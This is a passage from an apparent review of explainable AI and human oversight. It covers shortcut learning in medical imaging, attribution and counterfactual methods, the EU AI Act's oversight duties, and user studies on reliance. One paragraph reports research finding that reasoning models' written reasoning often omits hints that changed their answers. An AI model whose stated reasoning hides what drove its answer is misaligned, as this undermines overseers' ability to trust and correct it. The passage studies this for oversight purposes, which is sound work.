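The same division applies to chest X-rays. If a classifier was trained only on frontal views, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should warn the radiologist to doubt its output on a side view, but a heatmap for that film may be meaningless. A film with a metal token will probably trigger no warning, but a heatmap centred on the token would show her what is wrong.

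Tomsett and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that both tools work. But the OOD detectors tested on CIFAR-100 accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. The example also requires the explanation to reflect what the network used, and the analyst to know something about camouflage that the network has not learned. If the heatmap highlights the lungs but the classifier has misread them, the explanation gives the radiologist no reason to doubt the classification.

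If the hospital routes the film with the token to the classifier alone, nobody sees the heatmap unless the hospital has someone check a sample of films routed this way.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

People who call explanation a prerequisite may mean that a team needs it to benefit from AI at all, to rely on the AI appropriately, or to hold someone accountable for the result, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

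The claim that teams cannot gain anything without explanations is too strong. In the hospital example, the team can outperform the classifier working alone if the radiologist receives the films on which the classifier is least confident, and she needs no explanation for this. The MASAI screening trial likewise routed mammograms by a risk score.

Appropriate reliance requires more, because the person has to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case. A good confidence score can help, as can experience of which cases the system gets wrong. Explanations are most clearly needed for confident errors that no score flags, such as the one caused by the token. But the National Academies committee warns that explanations can increase trust, and lead to overreliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarises DARPA's own user studies, which found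 that explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need the help.

Accountability involves answering a patient, a court or a regulator who asks why a decision was made. Time pressure matters much less here, since investigators can study an explanation weeks later. The explanation must be faithful, however, because a plausible but false one could misplace the blame. Some questions of responsibility can be answered without explaining the output. If a hospital used a classifier on children although its maker had tested it only on adults, investigators can fault that choice without knowing how the network read a particular image.

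### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as appropriate, to:

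- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

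The article does not explicitly require an explanation of each output, and it mentions interpretation tools only as an example. Article 13 also requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A provider might meet these duties with explanations, but clear documentation, uncertainty displays and training could also help. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to Klein and colleagues' requirement that team members be able to redirect one another.

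Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. It supports accountability only indirectly, by making it harder for an organisation to claim that nobody could have intervened. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. These checks are required whether or not the system explains the match. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate.

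These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to a high-risk pneumonia classifier regulated as a medical device. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the requirements apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes substantially, and that the amendment does not define "substantially".

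The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about overreliance, but the hospital decides how many films they must read in an hour.

### Partners who are predictable but cannot explain themselves

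Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the people who use an AI system need to be able to predict its behaviour, and that explanations do little to help them. He compares such a system to a combat assault dog. The handler cannot know the dog's exact reasons, but he has trained with it and can tell when it is likely to behave unexpectedly. An animal psychologist may understand dogs' motives better than the handler does but be less able to predict what this dog will do.

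Wood also gives the example of his dog Buddy. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing for food Buddy only suspects is there and sniffing for food Buddy knows is there. Wood could describe each kind in detail to a stranger, but a description such as "faster and more frantic" is of little use to someone who does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. Wood thinks a soldier similarly learns an AI system's habits by training with it, and that an explanation cannot replace that experience.

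Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults. During a mission, however, they may be too short to include the factors that matter or too long to read. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read them. He also fears that explanations could make commanders think anyone can operate a system after general training, when each system needs a dedicated handler.

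He agrees with Klein and colleagues that team members must be able to predict one another, and disputes only how people acquire that ability. Experience is a good source if the system stays the same and the handler has enough time with it. Tomsett and colleagues describe a setting where neither condition holds. In a military coalition that forms quickly, an analyst who has not been trained on another country's software may have to use it on data unlike any the software has processed before.

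Experience with a system can also mislead when the system moves to a new place. A doctor who had learned how Chapagai and colleagues' classifier behaved on NIH films would not have expected it to miss almost every case of edema at Stanford. Explanations of its output on single films might not have revealed the problem either, because it lay in the threshold for reporting edema. Testing the classifier on labelled films from Stanford would have revealed it.

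### People who explain themselves poorly

Another objection is that human teams function even though people's explanations of their own decisions are often wrong. Kovite (2019) describes several experiments on this in *I, Black Box*. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. None of them gave the word pair as a reason. They said that they liked the box or that their mother used Tide.

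In another experiment, people looked at photographs of two women, chose the more attractive one, and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researcher secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected before they explained. Only 25% of these people noticed the swap, and the others readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. If colleagues can work together despite such inaccurate explanations, it seems unfair to demand accurate ones from a machine.

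Kovite, a military lawyer, argues instead from the same evidence that a machine able to explain its decisions accurately could be easier to correct than a person. People may not notice the assumptions behind their own mistakes, but engineers could find and change such assumptions in a machine. This would be an advantage of explainable AI even if teams can work without it.

Her argument depends on machine explanations being more faithful than human ones, which they often are not. Wood cites an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which two heatmaps of the same dog photograph look almost identical, though one supposedly shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". A radiologist who saw only the first heatmap might well find it convincing.

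There is also a reason to expect more explanation from machines than from people. A radiologist can often guess why a colleague misread a film, because they had similar training and make similar mistakes, but this doesn't help her guess that a classifier has relied on a metal token in the image.

### Whether testing is enough

People also rely on many tools they cannot explain, because tests have shown that the tools work. Wood makes this point about simple autonomous weapons, which he thinks soldiers can use if they know when the weapon will work and when it will not. A hospital might make the same argument for a classifier that was right on 920 of 1,000 test films.

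Tomsett and colleagues reply that nobody can guarantee performance when new data differ from the training data, and that there may be too little time to label new data and retrain. Even on films similar to the training data, the radiologist cannot tell from an accuracy of 92% which outputs are wrong. But an explanation cannot guarantee performance either, and heatmaps cannot replace a labelled sample from the second hospital.

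Explanations can help the hospital decide what to test. If heatmaps suggest that the classifier relies on metal tokens, engineers can cover the tokens on a set of labelled films, run the classifier again and count how many outputs change.

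## Explanation methods that show why a model fails

A heatmap is one kind of explanation that engineers can compute for a trained model. Other methods change the input until the output changes, find the training examples that most affected an output, or measure how much the model uses a concept that people can name. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer. A person still has to judge each explanation, and needs to know, for example, that a metal token is not evidence of pneumonia.

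### Feature attribution

Attribution methods give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. If N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the value of feature i is

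φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose a chest X-ray has a scanner label in one corner and an opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia. The classifier's predicted chance of pneumonia is 0.2 when engineers mask both, 0.6 with only the label visible, 0.3 with only the opacity visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the label first raises the prediction by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. Revealing it second raises the prediction by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. The label's value is the average of these two increases, 0.5. The opacity adds 0.1 when revealed first and 0.3 when revealed second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

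The label contributes more than twice as much as the opacity, which shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut. The output may still be right for this film, because the opacity is real. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would report pneumonia on a similar film with the label and clear lungs, and would miss pneumonia on one with the opacity but no label.

With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so SHAP, a widely used family of methods, usually approximates the Shapley values. The result also depends on how engineers remove a feature. For example, covering the opacity with a black square makes the film unlike any in the training data, so the classifier may react to the square rather than to the missing opacity.

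Gradient methods need much less computation. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explainable AI in medical imaging, describes how a saliency map highlights the pixels with the steepest gradients, where a small change in brightness would change the output most. The gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose a score equals the brightness x of a token up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although the token produced the whole score. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the total change in x. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the method attributes 1/3 × 3 = 1 to the token, which is the whole score.

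Each of these maps explains a single output. To look for patterns across many images, engineers can use SpRAy, which groups the images' maps by similarity. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes it as a way to find the distinct strategies a model has learned. A large group of maps centred on the corner of the film would suggest that the model is relying on a token or label there.

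### Counterfactuals, training examples and concepts

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Engineers search for an altered input x′ that minimises

L(f(x′), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want to reach, d measures the size of the change and λ sets how much size matters. In the Shapley example, removing the label is enough to lower the prediction from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing the opacity lowers it only to 0.6.

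For images, the smallest change that alters a model's prediction is often a faint pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person, so researchers use image generators to keep the altered images realistic. *RoentMod* uses a generator to add one finding at a time to chest X-rays that had none. Existing classifiers often gave higher probabilities to findings that had not been added as well.

Another approach traces an output to the training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test film t would change if a training film z had counted slightly more:

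I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the films that contributed most to a false alarm are healthy ones mislabelled as pneumonia, the labels are probably at fault. If nearly all of them carry the same token, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

Concept methods test whether a network's output depends on a concept that a person can name. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), engineers collect some films with scanner labels and some without. They train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups, which gives a direction v that represents the label. The TCAV score is the share of pneumonia films whose pneumonia logit rises when the activations move slightly along v. Engineers compare this score with the scores for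 random directions. TCAV tests a whole category at once, but only for concepts that someone thought to test.

### Shortcuts found in medical images

The best-known case dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported that their classifiers accurately detected the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources also predicted the disease. On X-rays from Spain, the classifier lost half its predictive performance.

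The team's saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained an image generator to make negative films look positive and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs were, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers. Such a generator learns what distinguishes the two sets of films, whether or not the classifier uses those differences, so the researchers ran the classifier on the altered films and found that its output reliably changed.

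Finally, they swapped the markers on real films. Swapping in a marker typical of positive films raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. This is stronger evidence than the maps because it measures how the classifier's output responds when one part of the image changes.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Testing on the Spanish films had already revealed the fall in performance without explainable AI, but the team found that some cues, such as the patient's position, work in both sets of films. A test at a second hospital can therefore miss a shortcut that would fail at a third.

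Later papers report similar findings. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps highlighted relevant areas of the lungs, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations. *Mask of Truth* reports SHAP maps showing that a model used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, to detect an enlarged heart. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) lists cases beyond X-rays, including models that predicted cancer patients' survival partly from patterns specific to each medical centre.

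Researchers have also begun to search inside the networks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier for collapsed lungs whose positive training cases all had a chest drain, so it could learn to detect the drain instead. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the classifier's internal representation of the X-rays into many separate features. An AI auditor then receives X-rays marked where one feature is strongest and rates that feature from 0 (a sign of the disease) to 10 (an irrelevant cue). The auditor's instructions give drains, wires, borders and text as examples, so the method is best suited to familiar kinds of cues. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the components of a chest X-ray model that carry a bias from annotations. It notes that earlier work had shown that such shortcuts exist,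 but not how networks implement them.

Some cues that models use are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that a patient's age, sex or race can act as an unintended predictor of disease in several kinds of medical image. *Mask of Truth* adds that an explanation map of a single image may not reveal scanner-specific noise, which can affect the whole image.

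### Comparing a model with a debiased copy

The methods so far explain an output after someone chooses to examine it. Two systems for image classifiers produce a warning and an explanation together. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) detects failures by comparing a classifier with a copy trained to rely on relevant attributes.

Engineers first ask the language model GPT-3 to list visible attributes of each category, such as whiskers for a cat. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns these phrases into vectors. The copy takes features from an early layer of the original classifier, and its own later layers learn to turn each image into a vector close to the attributes of the correct category. Its logit for a category is the average or the maximum similarity to that category's attributes. The system then measures disagreement as

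D(x) = −Σ p_c log q_c

where p_c is the original classifier's probability for category c and q_c is the copy's. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.95 for "water bird". If the copy gives it 0.90, D is 0.22. If the copy gives it 0.20, D is 1.54, and the system is likely to flag the photograph. The threshold comes from labelled validation images, in the same way as for average thresholded confidence.

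The table compares entropy with the version of DECIDER that uses the maximum. Matthews correlation measures how well the warnings match the actual failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Images | Failures caught: entropy, DECIDER | Right outputs passed: entropy, DECIDER | Matthews correlation: entropy, DECIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 49%, 61% | 80%, 86% | 0.28, 0.46 |
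| Hair colour (CelebA) | 42%, 44% | 96%, 96% | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Cats and dogs, with few cats in training | 42%, 58% | 92%, 96% | 0.34, 0.55 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 69%, 79% | 81%, 75% | 0.51, 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 78%, 84% | 62%, 55% | 0.38, 0.40 |

The gains were large for Waterbirds and for cats and dogs. On hair colour, only the version that uses the average helped much, with a correlation of 0.49. On CIFAR-100, DECIDER caught more failures mainly by flagging more images.

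On Waterbirds, softmax confidence caught 32% of the failures and entropy caught 49%. Both scores rank images in the same order when there are two categories, so this difference must come from their thresholds. A difference in thresholds cannot alone explain DECIDER's advantage over entropy, because DECIDER caught more failures and also passed more correct outputs.

DECIDER depends on its attribute lists. When Subramanyam and colleagues removed five attributes from each category, it caught 49% of the Waterbirds failures, about the same as entropy, though it still accepted slightly more correct predictions than entropy did. Replacing the trained copy with CLIP itself worked poorly. DECIDER also does not cover concept shift, so it would not help if a hospital changed its definition of pneumonia.

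To explain a failure, DECIDER gives every attribute a weight and adjusts the weights until the copy's probabilities match the original classifier's. In one example, the classifier labelled a cat as a dog, and DECIDER had to lower the weight of "thin whiskers" to reproduce the mistake. The researchers infer that the classifier relied too little on whiskers. But the attribute lists contain only relevant attributes, so the method could not identify the water behind a land bird as the cause of a mistake. The researchers show selected examples but do not measure how often the explanations are correct.

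### Ranking human-level concepts

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduces ORCA, which needs no training because it uses CLIP as the classifier. Each category has K concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. ORCA computes the similarity between the image and every concept of every category, and keeps the K most similar concepts. The simpler version, ORCA-B, predicts the category with the most concepts among these K, and its confidence is the fraction of the K that belong to that category. Confidence is therefore low when the top concepts come from several categories.

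ORCA-R also takes their order into account. The concept in position i gets the weight

wᵢ = log(K + 2 − i) / Σⱼ log(K + 2 − j)

With K = 5, the weights are 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11. If the two strongest concepts belong to "truck" and the other three to "automobile", ORCA-B predicts "automobile" with a confidence of 0.60, while ORCA-R predicts "truck" with a confidence of 0.52.

Standard CLIP confidently labelled a test image of a ship and a road as an automobile. ORCA was much less confident because its strongest concepts for the image included "four wheels" for automobiles and "trailer" for trucks. These concepts also help a person guess that the road caused the mistake. However, if a misleading cue activated the concepts of only one category, ORCA would be confidently wrong too.

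The main measure is the share of wrong outputs that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the right ones. On ImageNet photographs, this share fell from 72.9% with softmax to 69.2% with ORCA-B, and on EuroSAT satellite images it fell from 80.2% with softmax to 71.3% with ORCA-R. The paper's abstract reports these gains as 3.7 and 9 points, but they come from different versions. ORCA-R reached only 71.7% on ImageNet, and ORCA-B only 77.8% on EuroSAT. On another satellite set, RESISC45, ORCA-B did worse than softmax, at 86.3% compared with 80.4%. With either version, most errors on these three datasets still pass.

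### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. *From Explainable to Explained AI* argues that researchers lack methods to falsify and quantify explanations, and so cannot be confident in them. One test is to remove the highlighted region and compare the change in the output with the change from removing a random region of the same size. This test can fail when two cues carry the same information. If either the token or the scanner label is enough for a high pneumonia score, removing only one does not change the score, even though the classifier uses both.

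Engineers can also replace the network's parameters with random numbers. This erases what the network learned about pneumonia, so the heatmap should change a lot. If it looks much the same, it mostly reflects the X-ray film rather than what the network learned.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a stricter test in which they planted the shortcuts. In a set of hand X-rays labelled by bone age, they added a hospital tag to the films of children before puberty. In other versions they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if adding it to other films changed the output to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

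The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Its values measure how similar two images are, from about 0 for unrelated images to 1 for identical ones. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back through the network.

| Method | Reliant model and ideal map, film with tag | Normal model and ideal map, film with tag | Reliant and normal models, film without tag |
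|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model ignored it. An engineer who saw only the maps could therefore reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map, but its maps for the two models were also very similar on films without the tag, which suggests that they depend heavily on the film. No attribution method reliably revealed the blurred background.

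The last column represents an engineer who does not suspect a tag and examines films without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. On their scale, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two models. But she would normally have no sound model to compare hers with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some of these methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

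TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between models that relied on a cue and normal models. Influence functions also required the engineer to choose a test film that contained the cue.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Classifiers that relied on a planted cue received a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. When the researchers told participants about possible cues, only the TCAV group had a median below 3, which was 2. Among people who had not heard about the cues,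 showing influential training examples also lowered the rating of sound models from 4 to 3, so part of its effect was to make people doubt models in general.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heatmap, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not show what determined the answer. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays could describe an opacity in the left lung even though its answer was determined by the scanner label.

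Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When hints changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

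The test measures only whether the reasoning omits a known cause. The rest of the text may still reflect steps that the model used, and reasoning that mentions a hint is useful evidence of a problem. Arora and colleagues' model often wrote that it was not confident before it abstained. To find out whether the written doubt led to the abstention, researchers would have to edit the text and check whether the model still abstains.

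### What developers do with explanations

In *Faulty or Ready*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they look for failures in image classifiers. Each received an invented case in which an intern had trained a model to recognise rooms for blind people. The researchers had planted problems in the case, such as a television in every training photograph of a living room. The training photographs also came from the web and looked more professional than the ones users would take.

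Almost all the participants who used explanations used only saliency maps. Some looked for irrelevant objects that the model relied on. More experienced participants also used the general shape of the maps to judge whether the model had overfitted the training images. Others used the maps for a last check before deployment or to show clients how the model worked. One participant said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." However, a model that relies on a shortcut can also reach such high accuracy when the test set comes from the same source as the training data.

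Participants typically formed a guess about the cause of an error, changed the data or the model, and checked whether the results improved. Only three tested the guess before making changes. One of them proposed masking everything except the white parts of kitchen photographs to see whether the predicted probability of "kitchen" rose. Such a test takes far less computation than training a new model for each guess, but participants said it was difficult to do.

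Some participants in Balayn and colleagues' interviews wanted summaries of the objects a model uses across many images, and text they could search for a suspected cue such as a pacemaker. The researchers showed the more experienced participants an existing method that produces such explanations, but only half could think of a use for it. The interviews predate current tools, and participants responded to a hypothetical case, so their answers may differ from what they do at work.

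## How explanations change what people accept

A radiologist who sees a film with a classifier's output and a heatmap still has to accept or reject the output. The heatmap may lead her to accept more correct outputs, more wrong ones, or both, so researchers have to measure how often she accepts each kind.

### Two measures of reliance

Let a be the share of right advice that people accept and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. Underreliance is a low a, and overreliance is a high b. In a task with two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice leaves the right answer. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the team's accuracy is therefore

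accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and people accept 85% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. If an explanation raises these rates to 92% and 55%, people accept 56 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones in every 1,000 cases, and the team's accuracy rises from 80% to 82.6%.

If a distribution shift cuts the AI's accuracy to 60% and the acceptance rates stay the same, the explanation lowers the team's accuracy from 75% to 73.2%, because people accept 42 more right answers but 60 more wrong ones. With these acceptance rates, the explanation helps only if the AI is right in more than 68% of cases, which is why it helps on familiar cases but does harm on unfamiliar ones.

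Even where accuracy rises, people become worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between a and b shrinks from 45 to 37 percentage points. The team's accuracy rises only because most of the extra advice people accept is right.

Acceptance rates also include cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice. Suppose the classifier is right on 100 films. The radiologist would have read 80 of them correctly by herself, and she corrects her answer on 5 of the other 20 after seeing the advice. She accepts 85% of the right advice, but it corrects only a quarter of her mistakes. To distinguish corrected answers from answers that were already right, researchers ask for a first answer before they show the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first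 answers that they keep despite wrong advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used these relative measures, and another ten counted only how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not carry over to radiologists.

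### Explanations added to a confidence score

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people who can already see the AI's confidence. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, while people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

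Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, chosen by either an attribution method or one of the researchers. For LSAT questions, the explanation was a short written argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy in any of the tasks. They often raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

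In a pilot study with 150 people, the researchers had found one likely cause of overreliance. If a review started with praise and ended with criticism, and only the praise was highlighted, a reader could stop after the first sentence. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced overreliance, but it helped less when the AI was right. For the main study, the researchers therefore added an adaptive version, which highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median.

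On each set of 50 reviews, the adaptive version gave the opposing evidence for 7 of the AI's 8 wrong answers and for only 18 of its 42 right ones, yet it produced little net change. Participants who saw only the confidence score may already have had most of the warning about which reviews to read carefully, since the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews below the median score and on only 1 of the 25 above it.

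### Advice on unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found that the rates at which people accept advice change after a shift, whereas the worked example keeps them the same. Two of their datasets contained records on American defendants, and the task was to predict whether someone would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. The third contained short online biographies, and the task was to identify the person's profession.

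To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the dataset, and tested it on younger ones as well. For the biographies, they trained it on longer texts and also tested it on ones under 281 characters. The AI's accuracy was about 10 points lower on the younger defendants and 7 points lower on the short biographies. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases with the AI's help.

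In the defendant task, people agreed with the AI less often when the case was unfamiliar, and they accepted less of its wrong advice. A change like this can remove the harm in the worked example. If the AI is right in 60% of cases and people with the explanation still accept 92% of its right advice, the team breaks even when they accept 50.5% of its wrong advice instead of 55%. In the biography task, however, people agreed with the AI more often in unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate there. Perhaps a short text gave them less to base their own judgement on.

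Liu and colleagues also compared fixed highlights with interactive explanations, which let participants change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see whether the prediction changed. Participants rated the interactive explanations as more useful in the tasks about defendants, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. They were also more likely to focus on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

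### Explanations and sources in language model answers

Language models usually add details to support their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional AI system, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

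Without an explanation or sources, people accepted 67.2% of the right answers and 78.2% of the wrong ones. They did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 78.2% and of wrong answers to 82.8%. It also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, with 28% wanting to ask one, compared with 65% of those given neither an explanation nor sources.

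Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 68.2%, so people became better at telling the two apart. But most participants never opened a link. They did so in 26% of the cases where links were available, and then spent about two minutes on the question instead of one. When the system was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The links also led mostly to accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources language models give.

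Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The average without any explanation was 73%, so people were only slightly less likely to accept a wrong answer with a contradictory explanation than with none. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and these may have differed from the others in other ways.

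### Explanations and separate verdicts on car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings according to three car experts. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. Another quarter also got a written explanation of the advice, a third quarter got separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and the last quarter got both the explanation and the verdicts.

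Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33), which increased the probability of a correct decision by about 3 percentage points. People accepted 74.6% of correct advice with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of incorrect advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

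The table sets these results beside those of Kim and colleagues. The changes in accuracy follow from the formula above.

| Added to the advice | AI right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | +3.2 points |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 50% | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | +8.1 points |
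| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% | +2.9 points |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | 75% | 70% → 75% | 58% → 64% | +2.2 points |

In both experiments, explanations raised acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. The worked example assumes the opposite, so it makes explanations look worse than they did in these experiments. If the acceptance rates for the car listings stayed the same, explanations would still raise accuracy by about one point with an AI that was right only half the time.

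The separate verdicts were riskier. Showing them had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy, and made almost no difference when the two verdicts disagreed. When they agreed, people accepted 80.0% of correct advice instead of 70.8%, but rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%. At these rates, the verdicts would lower accuracy if the AI were right on fewer than about 58% of listings. The researchers had selected the listings so that agreement between the verdicts did not indicate whether the advice was right. Outside the experiment it might, but both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

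In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) also used car prices. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that only half of its advice was right. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a right first answer for wrong advice, and how often they corrected a wrong first answer.

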